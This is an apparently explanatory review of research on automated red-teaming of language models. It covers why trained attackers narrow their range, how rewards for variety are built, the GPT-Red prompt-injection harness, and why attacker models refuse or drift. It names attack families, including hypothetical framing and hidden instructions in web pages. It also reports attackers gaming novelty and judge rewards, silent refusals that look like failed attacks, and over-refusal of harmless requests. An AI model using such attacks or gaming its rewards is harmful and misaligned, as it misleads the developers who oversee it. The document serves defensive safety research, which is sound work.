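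| Run | ADR (95% interval) | ADR adjusted for length | First-attempt success, before and after | Successes using hypothetical framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 4% → 85% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 0% → 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 0% → 77% | 32% |

The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their spread while becoming far more successful, but the spread grew before it shrank. In the first run, ADR rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66. A developer who checked only early in training would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

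Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes. With the runs combined, it made up 14% of successes over the first three updates and 63% over the last three. Format transformation, which asks for the content as a list, a translation or a piece of code, fell from 65% to 16%. Role play never exceeded 9.3% of an update's successes, and claims of official authority never exceeded 2.8%.

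Unlike the other runs, the third was not dominated by any one family. Hypothetical framing and invented backstories each supplied about 30% of the successes at the last update, yet ADR had fallen as far as in the other runs. Attacks within each family must therefore have become more alike, which a developer who counted only families would miss. Few were outright copies, however. Near-duplicates rose from less than 5% to between 13% and 21% of the pairs of attacks on the same goal.

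Some of the fall in ADR comes from longer attacks. Their average length nearly doubled in the first run and more than doubled in the third, and the encoder places long texts closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss of spread shrank to between 28% and 32%. This analysis was not planned in advance. In two of the runs, nearly all the late attacks also fell into the longest of its three length bands, where lengths still varied.

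Another complication is that Tava ended the runs after seeing that ADR was clearly below 0.75 in all three, partly to save money. Since ADR fluctuates (in the first run it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), stopping at a low point can exaggerate the loss and makes the estimates look more certain than they are. But this could hardly account for the whole decline, which took at least a dozen updates in every run.

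### Six possible causes

Tava's first study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show what caused the narrowing. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared three versions of the same training. One trained both the attacker and the defender as before, one kept the defender frozen, and one trained both but halved the attacker's learning rate. Each version had only one run.

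| Version | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Both models train | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Frozen defender | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Both train, half the learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Tava considers six possible causes: the defender's adaptation, the higher success rate of some attacks, the reward's reinforcement of those attacks, the selection of training examples, a few oversized updates, and the way variety is measured.

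**The defender's adaptation.** Attacks can narrow even when the defender does not adapt. A defender that learns to resist attacks might leave fewer kinds that work, but Tava concludes that narrowing does not need this adaptation, because the attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen defender than against one in training. Tava estimates that defender training delayed narrowing by about six attacker updates.

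A delay roughly fits the argument for self-play, since resisted attacks stop earning reward, but the estimate is weak. The first two versions were identical until after the second update, when their ADR values already differed by 0.16 by chance. With one run of each, chance could also explain part of the later gap. The defender was also trained only lightly, with about 12 small optimisation steps each time. Late in training, 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against it, about as many as against the frozen defender. A defender that learned faster might do more to keep the attacker searching.

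If some attacks work better from the start, any attacker that learns from success will concentrate on them. Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous round. In the first 12 rounds, new attacks whose closest match had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than those whose closest match had failed. The difference was the same with a frozen defender, and it didn't shrink after the defender trained.

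The advantage appears in every version, but Tava's results don't show why. The defender may be weak against certain attacks, or the judge may count them as successes too often. Casper and colleagues had seen a judge steer an attacker this way. When they used a classifier trained on a ready-made set of true and false claims, it marked 95% of the answers as false, but the answers were mostly toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. Tava used a single classifier as the judge, and no person checked its decisions.

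In the two-style example, the reward narrows the attacks by reinforcing those that succeed, and the records fit this mechanism. At each of the 72 attacker updates in the first study, the successful attacks on a goal were closer together than the valid attacks on that goal as a whole. Training on the successful attacks should therefore pull the attacker towards a narrower range.

When both models trained, the share of attacks that began with the most common four-word opening rose from between 7% and 16% around the ninth update to between 83% and 88% by the end. While the opening was spreading, attacks that used it had a positive average advantage. Once most attacks used it, their average advantage fell to near zero and the average for other attacks was negative, as the GRPO formula predicts when most of a group succeeds.

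Tava does not call this proof. The study didn't measure whether an attack became more likely after an update that rewarded it. In the three earlier runs, an attack family's share of the successes also poorly predicted whether its share of all attacks would grow in the next round, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.15. The direct test would be to change the reward and see whether the narrowing stops.

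Tava rules out the selection of training examples as a cause of the narrowing. Each update used at most 512 attacks, which the software picked at random from the 1,170 to 1,490 that carried a training signal. An unlucky selection might have favoured one style, but the selected attacks were as varied as the full set, and the mix of families differed by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

A few oversized updates moved the attacker very far from the base model, and it might never have fully recovered its variety. The largest was the second update against the frozen defender, when the measured KL divergence reached 2,562, compared with less than 3 at most other updates. Halving the learning rate avoided such jumps, but the attacker still lost 29% of its spread. Tava therefore rules out large updates as the main cause, although they may have made the narrowing start earlier, since the version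 with the biggest jumps also narrowed first.

The half-rate attacker also took longer to succeed. After 12 updates, only 16% of its attacks worked, compared with 50% when both models trained at the full rate, so its near-perfect ADR at that stage partly reflects how little it had learned.

Attacks also grew longer in the follow-up. Adjusting for length raised the final ADR to 0.68 when both models trained, 0.57 when the defender was frozen, and 0.84 when the learning rate was halved. In the last case, length accounts for about half of the apparent drop in ADR.

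A second measure, which compares attacks by the three-word sequences they share, didn't fall. Attacks on the same goal had few sequences in common both before and after training. This contradicts the narrowing less than it seems to, because the measure barely registers a shared opening. Two 55-word attacks with the same first four words and nothing else in common share only two of 104 different sequences. Still, the evidence for narrowing depends heavily on how one encoder measures similarity. Tava didn't try another encoder or ask people to sort the attacks by strategy.

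Even a perfect measure of variety among attacks would not measure coverage. The untrained attackers in the first study wrote more varied attacks, but most of those attacks failed. With eight attempts per goal, the untrained attackers succeeded on 15% to 23% of the goals, while the trained attackers succeeded on all of them. One could argue that training only removed useless variety.

The success rates in the follow-up suggest that it removed more than that. When both models were training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time over the last six updates, and all other attacks 52%. With the frozen defender, the figures were 60% and 47%. By the end, the other attacks made up no more than a fifth of the total in either version. The attackers had largely stopped using attacks that worked about half the time, much as in the two-style example. But a different opening can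 still lead into the same strategy, so the number of distinct weaknesses they stopped testing is unknown.

Both studies are by one author and cover single-message attacks between one pair of small models. OpenAI also reported collapse while training GPT-Red, so the tendency isn't limited to small models.

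## Methods that reward variety, and what they recover

An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat itself, so researchers have also tried rewarding variety. They define variety in different ways. Two attacks can differ in wording, attack family, or the kind of harm or failure they produce.

Two hidden instructions telling the article-summarising assistant to give exercise advice differ only in wording if both are disguised as a note from the editor. If one is disguised as a message from the user instead, they belong to different attack families. If one is changed to make the assistant insert a link to a stranger's website, they expose different kinds of failure. New wording alone sometimes reveals a failure, as it did when Angell and colleagues reworded a request to Phi-4, but more often it adds another example of a failure the developer already knows about.

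### What each measure captures

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Level it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Share of short word sequences that attacks have in common | Wording |
| Embedding distance | Average distance between the attacks' embeddings | A mixture of wording and topic |
| Style distance | The same, after removing the directions in which the goals differ | Wording and attack family |
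| Category count or categorical distance | Number or spread of the labels a classifier gives the attacks | Whatever the labels describe, usually kind of harm |
| Transfer between targets | Share of attacks found on one target that work on another | None directly |

Embedding distance is the most common of these measures, but an attacker can score well on it with a narrow range of attacks. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, examined high-scoring attackers and found that their prompts still clustered in a few categories of harm. One attacker's questions varied in phrasing and in the person they mentioned, but all were about finding out where somebody lives. Values from different papers also aren't comparable, because each encoder model has its own scale.

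Yun and colleagues therefore proposed categorical distance, the share of prompt pairs that fall in different hazard categories. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, assigns each prompt to one of 11 categories. The distance is 0 when every prompt has the same label and about 0.83 when the prompts are spread evenly over six. A simple count of categories is easier to inflate. An attacker with 97% of its prompts in one category and 1% in each of three others covers four categories, but its categorical distance is only 0.06. Neither measure accounts for attack families, so an attacker could score well on both by requesting six kinds of harm with the same piece of role play.

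Transfer to other models is the hardest to interpret, because repetitive attacks can transfer very well or not at all. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. The attacker ended up writing almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on 91% of attempts against one Mistral model and on none against nine other models.

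### Bonuses for novelty

The obvious remedy is to pay the attacker for writing something new. Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues published in 2024, does this with a sum of rewards. As Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, set it out, the attacker receives

reward = harm score − KL penalty − gibberish penalty + unpredictability bonus + novelty of word sequences + novelty of meaning,

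where each term has a fixed weight. The two novelty terms compare the new attack with everything the attacker has written so far, one by shared word sequences and the other by embeddings.

Zhao and colleagues identified a flaw in the last term, which uses the average similarity to the whole history. Suppose an attacker has written 10,000 attacks and then finds one whose average similarity to them is only 0.1. After 100 copies of that attack, the average similarity of the next copy is still 0.11. The attacker can therefore keep copying an outlier and get almost the full bonus, and the longer the history, the less each copy reduces that bonus.

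The fixed weights also mean that if the target rarely fails, the attacker can get more reward from novelty than from success. Lee and colleagues saw this when they tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat. The attacks had an average embedding distance of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for their own method, but none drew a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues also saw the success rate fall drastically on safety-trained Llama models.

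The novelty bonus had produced varied attacks that failed on another target, but against GPT-4 Turbo it produced attacks that resembled one another and often worked. Beutel and colleagues measured an average success rate of 69% per attempt, although the rate varied enormously between their three training runs. The attacks scored 0.08 for variety, compared with 0.02 for reinforcement learning without the bonus, but they still looked "fairly uniform" to a human reader.

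*DiveR-CT* changes both parts of the reward. It compares each attack only with its k nearest neighbours in the history. If k is 10, ten copies of an outlier are enough to reduce the bonus for the next copy to its minimum. It also stops rewarding harm beyond a threshold. The attacker maximises novelty as long as its attacks are harmful enough on average and readable enough on average, which Zhao and colleagues write as a contest between the attacker and two adjustable weights:

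max over attacker, min over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of E[ novelty − λ₁ × (shortfall in harm) − λ₂ × (excess gibberish) ].

While the attacks fall short of the harm threshold, λ₁ grows and pushes the attacker towards more harmful results. Once they pass it, λ₁ shrinks and novelty matters more. The argument for this design is that an attack with a harm score of 0.96 is hardly more useful than one with 0.83. The score often reflects the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the harm, and rewarding ever higher scores encourages the attacker to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

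Zhao and colleagues report that their method produces more varied attacks than the curiosity-driven method at several levels of success, and that targets trained on those attacks are more resistant. However, the harm condition applies to average harm across attacks, while the attacker is rewarded for novelty on every attack, including those that fail. In principle, it could meet the threshold with similar attacks that reliably work and earn its novelty reward from harmless ones. Variety is therefore more informative when measured only among successful attacks.

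### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the attacker's average reward, which an attacker can do by always writing the single best prompt. Lee and colleagues instead trained the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method meant to make the probability of each prompt proportional to its reward. Two prompts with the same reward should then appear equally often.

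The reward for a prompt x is

R(x) = exp( average log-probability that the answer is harmful / β ) × (base model's probability of x)^(1/γ).

The second factor favours fluent text, and β and γ control how sharply the reward separates good prompts from mediocre ones. Training minimises

( log Z + log p(x) − log R(x) )²,

where p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x, and Z is a learned number that stands for the total reward of all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, p(x) equals R(x)/Z, which is the intended proportion. The formula works for any prompt, including old ones, so training can return to stored successes that the attacker no longer writes.

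Sampling prompts in proportion to their reward guarantees less variety than it seems to. Suppose two prompts are equally fluent, and the judge gives the answers to the first a 90% probability of being harmful and the answers to the second 60%. At β = 1, the attacker should write the first prompt 1.5 times as often as the second. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 58, and at β = 0.01 it is about 4 × 10^17. Yun and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an optimum of the same form, so GFlowNets share the difficulty of choosing a penalty that preserves variety without giving up success.

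Lee and colleagues tested β values between 0.01 and 1 and found that the attacker lost either much of its variety or much of its success. They therefore added a second stage. During GFlowNet training, they saved every prompt that passed thresholds for harm and fluency. They then fine-tuned the original model, rather than the trained attacker, on the saved prompts, weighting them equally. This stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

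The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer from Gemma-2b-it rose from 12% after the first stage to 85% after the second. Between 23% and 77% of the prompts also worked on each of ten models that the attacker had not been trained against. In a separate experiment, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat worked on GPT-4o.

Zhao and colleagues objected that the approach depends on a starting set of about 3,000 curated attacks and gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of successful attacks. A GFlowNet can keep reusing a successful attack once it is stored, but something else has to produce that attack first.

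### Closing off the easy attacks

Yun and colleagues' later test supports that objection. They trained several attackers with the same number of queries against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and sorted the results by hazard category. The attacker without a reward for variety repeated one question about network access almost word for word. The novelty bonus and the GFlowNet method both increased variety, but only within one kind of harm. The attacker with the novelty bonus asked about different kinds of network weakness, all classed as non-violent crimes, and the GFlowNet attacker's prompts were all privacy violations.

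Active Attacks makes the easy attacks stop working. The attacker trains as usual for a fixed number of steps, and the software saves its successful prompts. The target, instructed to refuse, then writes a refusal to each saved prompt and trains on those refusals. Next, the software resets the attacker to its original weights and clears its store of past attempts, so it starts afresh against a harder target. After several rounds, a final attacker trains on the prompts saved from all of them.

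Any single attacker in this procedure may still settle on a narrow range of attacks. The variety comes from combining attackers that settled on different ranges, which is also why resetting the weights matters. Tava's attackers, which kept their weights, narrowed their range even while the defender was training. Yun and colleagues found that variety grew with each round until the fifth, then levelled off. The extra training of the target added about 6% to the running time.

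With Active Attacks, the GFlowNet attacker's prompts covered 6 of the 11 hazard categories instead of one. This is a clear improvement, but the count includes some weak examples. The example for the "specialized advice" category is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, and the target gave an ordinary answer. Another example asks for a moral opinion about wanting to hurt people. A category label shows that the classifier flagged something of that kind, not that the target failed in a way a developer would want to fix. Five categories remained empty, and the labels don't show whether the target was safe in those categories or the attacker failed to find a weakness.

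### Specifying the variety in advance

Researchers can list the kinds of attack they want rather than rely on training to find variety. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) is one of several search methods that keep an archive of the best solution of each type. Researchers choose features, such as the kind of harm and the style of attack, and each combination of values becomes a cell in a grid. The search takes an attack from the archive and has a language model rewrite it for another cell. A judge then compares the new attack with the one already in that cell, and the archive keeps the better one.

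Attacks compete only within their own cell, so a very effective piece of role play can't displace a mediocre attack of another type. The archive therefore preserves variety along its axes, but people have to choose them. If no axis covers language, the search keeps a Welsh attack only if it is the best in its cell. Zhao and colleagues add that the method needs hand-written prompts for rewriting and judging, plus a collection of human attacks to start from. Lee, Beutel and Yun and their respective colleagues all mention the method but didn't include it in their experiments, so how it compares with the trained attackers is an open question.

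Beutel and colleagues split the problem in two. An ordinary language model first generates thousands of different goals, and the attacker then learns to achieve whichever goal it receives. The goals are supposed to supply the variety in kinds of failure. To vary the style of attack as well, the team had the attacker make five attempts at each goal, with its previous attempts in view. The total reward is a product:

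R = success × similarity to a sample attack × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to a sample attack written for that goal. The difference term applies only to later attempts. The team multiplied the terms so that a high score on one couldn't make up for a low score on another. A completely new attack that fails therefore gets no reward, whereas it would still get a good one if the terms were added. The brevity term was necessary because the attacker could easily make its attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

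For the difference term, the team wanted to compare style and ignore subject matter. They took the embeddings of all the sample attacks in a training batch, found the directions in which those embeddings lie, and subtracted that part from every attack's embedding. If s(p) is what remains of attack p, the reward for attempt T is

1 − max over earlier attempts t of similarity( s(p_t), s(p_T) ).

If a method compares each new attempt with the most similar earlier one, much as *DiveR-CT* does with nearest neighbours, a single close copy among the earlier attempts removes most of the reward for variety.

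The table gives the results for jailbreaks, attacks that try to make the target break its safety rules. Each figure is an average over ten attempts per goal and three training runs, and the success rates are shares of attempts. A general moderation classifier checked whether each answer broke policy, and a language model checked whether it met the specific goal.

| Attacker | Overall variety | Style variety | Broke general policy | Met its own goal |
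|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | – |
| Trained on general policy alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Trained on separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| The same, with several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, with the style measure | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The attacks became more varied but mostly missed their assigned goals. Beutel and colleagues explain that it was hard to meet a specific goal while also breaking general policy, so the attackers mostly learned just to break policy. Because the reward averaged the two scores, an attack that broke policy but missed its goal could still earn half the maximum reward. The team mentions the option of multiplying the scores, which would have removed this partial reward but left the attacker with little reward to learn from at the start.

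In the prompt-injection experiments, an attacker could succeed only by meeting its specific goal. The multi-step attackers did so on 35% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for a prompted attacker. The version with the style measure scored 0.62 for style variety, and the version without it scored 0.50. A long list of goals increases the variety of failures only if the attacker has to meet them to earn its reward.

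*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* takes the idea further by also supplying the attack style. For each goal, a large language model proposes specific examples and ways to disguise the request. The pipeline combines these into 36,220 training prompts, each of which specifies what to aim for and how to hide it. The best attacker succeeded on 85% of attempts at the trained goals, compared with 34% before training. On new goals, judged by a separate set of automatic detectors, its success rate rose from 21% to 29%, and an attacker trained against a different target reached 38%.

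Training made the successful attacks slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. The researchers therefore tried an extra reward for attacks whose embeddings lay far from a reference set written by the untrained model. In one configuration, this reward slightly lowered success on the trained goals, raised success on new ones, and made the attacks more varied than the untrained model's. In the configuration that had worked best without the extra reward, training with it collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. Limited computing power restricted the team to one run per setting and to equal weights for success and variety, so better tuning might prevent the collapse.

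When the researchers read the attacks, however, they couldn't identify any new features in those from the attacker with the extra reward. This might be because the extra reward increases with an attack's distance from the old attacks, not from the other new ones, so the attacker could get a high reward by moving all its attacks in the same direction.

Generated goals can also omit a detail needed to test the intended failure. One of the new goals was to make the target leak data through the web address of an image. The generated instructions often left out the image requirement, so the attacker wrote related attacks that the detector didn't count, and none succeeded.

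### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red is by far the largest attempt to train an attacker that doesn't settle on one style. Wallace and colleagues explicitly aimed for variety, even among attacks with the same goal, because if each attacker had only one style, the developer would have to train many specialised ones.

GPT-Red works inside a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and carries out its commands. It has a terminal for writing files and running programs, and a second tool for querying the defender. GPT-Red saves a draft attack to a file and submits the file's location. The harness inserts the draft at a fixed point in the defender's task, such as one search result or the body of one email, and runs the defender from there. GPT-Red gets back a record of what the defender did and feedback from the judges, often with the probability the defender assigned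 to each token. It can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that combines several strategies.

The rules let the attacker alter only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, and it usually sees only the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules. For jailbreaks, further filters reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have. They also reject requests that contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to transform it, for example by translating it. These filters stop the attacker from cheating, but the attacker also learns to avoid anything they reject, including real weaknesses that look implausible.

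In each round of self-play, the software picks one defender from a group. The attacker can experiment on it first, but only the final attack counts, and an invalid one earns nothing. The defender has to complete the user's task as well as resist the attack, so it can't win by refusing to do anything.

In a smaller experiment with this algorithm, the attacker's success rate rose, dipped when the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and rose again when it found another. Crude attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early, while more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later. Later versions of the attacker were also better against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker had improved overall rather than exchanging one skill for another. When the team trained only the attacker, the attacker did well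 against the defender it had trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. This agrees with Tava's finding that an attacker lost variety sooner against a frozen defender, although Wallace and colleagues give no figures for their comparison.

In preliminary self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker still often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues report that adding many defenders helped, especially defenders that were robust to different types of attack.

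Training an attacker against several defenders might teach it more attack families, depending on how much the defenders' weaknesses differ. Suppose there are three defenders, each vulnerable to a different family. An attacker that uses one family against all three succeeds a third of the time, while one that first probes each defender for its weakness can succeed every time. But if all three share a weakness, one family always works and the attacker gains nothing by learning others. GPT-Red trained against a series of OpenAI's own models, which may share weaknesses.

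There is less evidence for the remedy than the project's scale would suggest. In the main test, the attacker from an early training run attacked nine frozen defenders. The team then tried the attacks found on each defender against the other eight. Many didn't transfer, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

But failure to transfer has other explanations. The harness lets the attacker refine a prompt against one defender until it works, and the same strategy with slightly different wording might then fail against another. Even Lee and colleagues' most repetitive attacker failed to transfer to nine out of ten models. The test suggests that GPT-Red adapted its attacks to the defender in some way, but not that the attacks belonged to different families or that those on any one defender were varied. The test also didn't include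 an attacker trained on a single defender, which would have shown whether training on additional defenders made the difference.

Wallace and colleagues inspected the finished model's attacks and found "strong diversity", even among attempts at the same task, but they give no measurement. They also found that examples or general advice could steer the model towards particular strategies, so a developer could request a neglected family by name. Other details cast some doubt on the diversity. Attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning worked reliably against a wide range of models, although using many defenders was supposed to discourage such universal strategies. At least three of the eight randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix use this strategy. Eight examples are too few to estimate how often the attacker relies on it, but counting the families in a few thousand attacks would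 have settled the matter.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks than on its main task. Variety among prompt injections is weak evidence about those areas.

### Whether more variety means more failures found

The best evidence that variety helps comes from training a target to refuse one attacker's prompts, then attacking it with another's. An attack that still works exposes a weakness that training on the first attacker's prompts didn't fix. This test is similar in spirit to Li and colleagues' rule for counting new failures.

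Yun and colleagues ran this experiment in both directions. After Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts, 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts still worked. After it trained on the Active Attacks prompts, only 0.07% of the GFlowNet attacker's prompts did. The paper's headline improvement of more than 400 times is the ratio of these two numbers, and it is so large mainly because the second is close to zero. The first number also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points over three runs. But the pattern held for all four targets, with averages of 28% and 0.24%, so Active Attacks seems to have found weaknesses that the GFlowNet attacker missed.

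The training may have worked partly by making the target more cautious in general. Some of the prompts from Active Attacks were harmless questions, and a model trained to refuse them may start to refuse similar ones. Yun and colleagues found little change in the trained target's performance on six standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they would hardly detect a new reluctance to give medical advice.

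This kind of experiment can only compare attackers with each other. Lee and colleagues found that a target trained on their GFlowNet attacker's prompts resisted the other trained attackers best, while targets trained on the other attackers' prompts couldn't withstand the GFlowNet attacker. It then looked like the most thorough attacker available. A year later, more than a quarter of the prompts from Active Attacks got past targets trained on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts. A still more thorough attacker might get past targets trained on prompts from Active Attacks.

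Other results are harder to attribute to variety. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled. Succeeding at more tasks is close to finding more failures, but GPT-Red had trained for both skill and variety, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The general-purpose attacker's gain on new goals does isolate the effect of a reward for variety, but only in a single run with one setting, and another setting made training collapse. ASPIRE's exploring search found more unique vulnerabilities than its exploiting one, but the two differed in how they chose the next attempt, and neither was rewarded for making its attacks different.

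However, when Beutel and colleagues gave their jailbreak attacker several attempts and rewarded it for making them different, the attempts' overall variety, measured with embeddings, rose from 0.11 to 0.15, while the share that met the specific goal it was given fell from 15% to 3%.

A more direct test would use a target with a known set of separate weaknesses, which researchers could plant through training. They would give the same number of attempts to two attackers that differ only in their reward for variety, then count the weaknesses each one exposed. Without a known set of weaknesses, a comparison can show that one attacker found failures that another missed, but not how many both missed.

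## Refusal inherited from the attacker's own safety training

An attacker model may refuse to write some attacks even when it is rewarded for variety. Developers train most capable models to refuse harmful requests, and a red-teaming goal usually contains one. For example, to test whether a target would help someone stalk a former partner, the attacker has to write a convincing request for that help. The developer's instruction to write it closely resembles one from a stalker trying to get past the target's safeguards, and the attacker model can't check who sent it.

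Models also refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), superficial cues such as safety-related keywords often trigger this over-refusal. Instructions for an attacker model are full of such cues, since they name the harm and usually contain words like "jailbreak". *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the attacker had to reword a history question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge. The attacker replied that it couldn't give a historically inaccurate answer, although nobody had asked for one.

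Some of this reluctance can be present before the usual safety training begins. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, when given 200 harmful requests, the base model of Qwen refused 97.5%, that of Llama 47.5% and that of Ministral 29.5%. These models had not yet learned to follow instructions. Their refusals may be because developers now filter the pretraining data or add examples of safe behaviour to it.

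### Open refusal, silent refusal and drift

Suppose the testers want an instruction, hidden in a web page, that makes the article-summarising assistant reveal the user's home address. If the attacker openly refuses, it replies that it can't help. Many systems expect the reply in a fixed format, with separate fields for the plan and the attack, so the software can't parse the refusal and reports an error, which somebody will probably notice.

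Software that accepts free text may not detect even an explicit refusal. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical conversations, Claude Sonnet attacked another copy of Claude. When the attacker refused, the software sent the refusal to the target as if a user had written it and scored the target's reply as a normal turn, which made the target look safer than it was.

In a silent refusal, the attacker fills in every field correctly, but the text contains no attack. The software inserts an apology or an ordinary sentence into the web page, the assistant summarises the article, and the judge records a failed attack. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found a stranger version, in which the attacker wrote a properly formatted injection that warned the target not to trust the injected instructions. In the log, it looks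 as if the target resisted. *ATTCK-R* (2026) describes both open and silent refusals by Llama-3.3-70B, including long conversations in which the attacker never made a real attempt.

An attacker can also start properly and drift away from its goal. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to write attacks. In preliminary conversations of 30 turns, the attacker began to abandon its goal and copy the target's helpful tone after about 15 turns. By the last ten, it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. A search for refusal phrases would miss this, because the messages are well formed and contain no refusal. The target would appear to have withstood 30 turns of attack when it had faced perhaps 15.

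Drift may have little to do with safety training. Owiredu-Ashley attributes it to the attacker having learned from single messages, which let the target's cooperative text increasingly shape the attacker's writing in long conversations. The study doesn't test this explanation or report how often drift occurred. Limiting conversations to ten turns and telling the attacker to keep to its goal reduced drift.

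Automatic counts of refusals can also be too high. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of models that try to break into a computer system, found through a manual check that all 91 refusals its software had logged for Claude were error messages from an overloaded server.

### How often attackers refuse

The highest published refusal rate is GPT-4's, which refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary trials for Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA* (March 2026). The figure is a poor guide to current models, because GPT-4 was three years old by then and the paper doesn't give the number of requests. The refusals do explain why the project needed a purpose-trained attacker.

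That attacker still refused three times in about 115 rounds (less than 3%). All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two goals about malicious code. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. If so, the wording of a target's refusals can protect it from further attacks in a test, though not from a human attacker. Owiredu-Ashley describes the loss as three of Gemini's ten possible turns, but Gemini's five conversations averaged 8.2 rounds, so the loss was three of 41. With only one conversation for each goal and target, chance probably affected the comparison between targets more than the refusals did.

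Liu and colleagues provide much larger samples. In their version of self-play, a single model plays both attacker and defender with the same weights. They collected attacks from three points in the second half of training and used another language model to identify refusals.

| Attacker | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,144 of 4,527 | 25.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, altered to refuse less | 339 of 4,705 | 7.21% |
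| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3,121 | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 of 4,691 | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 of 4,698 | 0.11% |

How cautious a model is with users doesn't predict how often it refuses as an attacker. Before self-play, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 86% and 88% of the toxic prompts in one benchmark. As attackers, one refused a quarter of the time and the other almost never. Developers therefore have to measure attacker refusal directly.

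Training should discourage refusals, because an attacker that refuses doesn't make the target fail. But here the same model is also rewarded for refusing as the defender, and Liu and colleagues describe Llama's safety behaviour as leaking from one role into the other. Self-play more likely worsens this problem, although they interpret the altered variant's lower refusal rate as a sign of a partial cure. Before self-play, that variant gave safe answers to only 1.4% of the toxic prompts, and afterwards to 85%. It started with almost no tendency to refuse, so its attacker probably acquired its 7.21% refusal rate from training as a defender. Measuring attacker refusals before self-play would settle the question, but the paper doesn't include that measurement.

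The 25% may also overstate what is typical. Liu and colleagues put the probability of the behaviour across checkpoints (saved versions of the model) at less than 10%, so the three they sampled may have been unusually bad. Of two versions trained with the same random seed for sampling prompts, one had begun to refuse by step 200 and the other had not.

These refusals may do little harm when the attacker is used to train a defender. The Llama defender's rate of harmful answers to one set of jailbreaks fell from 67.5% to 21.4% despite its attacker's refusals, but half of its training prompts came straight from a dataset, which may have limited the damage. Liu and colleagues also compared the two versions that differed at step 200. The version whose attacker had begun to refuse gave harmful answers to 26.2% of the same jailbreaks, compared with 33.2% for the other, but it also complied with slightly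 fewer harmless requests (80.8% against 84.4%). Both gaps are smaller than the typical spread among the eight checkpoints the team tested, so they could be due to chance.

Results for newer commercial models are patchier. The Claude attacker in *MultiTurnPSB* refused at the second turn in 37 of 466 conversations (7.9%), while GPT-4o-mini never refused. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write prompt injections through a search that keeps the most promising attempts and develops them further. Among the outcomes of searches that found no working injection, 37% were empty because the model openly refused, and another 10% were silent refusals.

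The team then changed the attacker's instructions and the scoring to discourage refusals. Empty outcomes fell to 2%, but silent refusals, which software mistakes for failed attacks, rose to 21%. Together, the two fell from about 47% to 23%. A developer who counted only formatting errors would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-5-mini, which the researchers attribute to GPT-5's better grasp of complex instructions.

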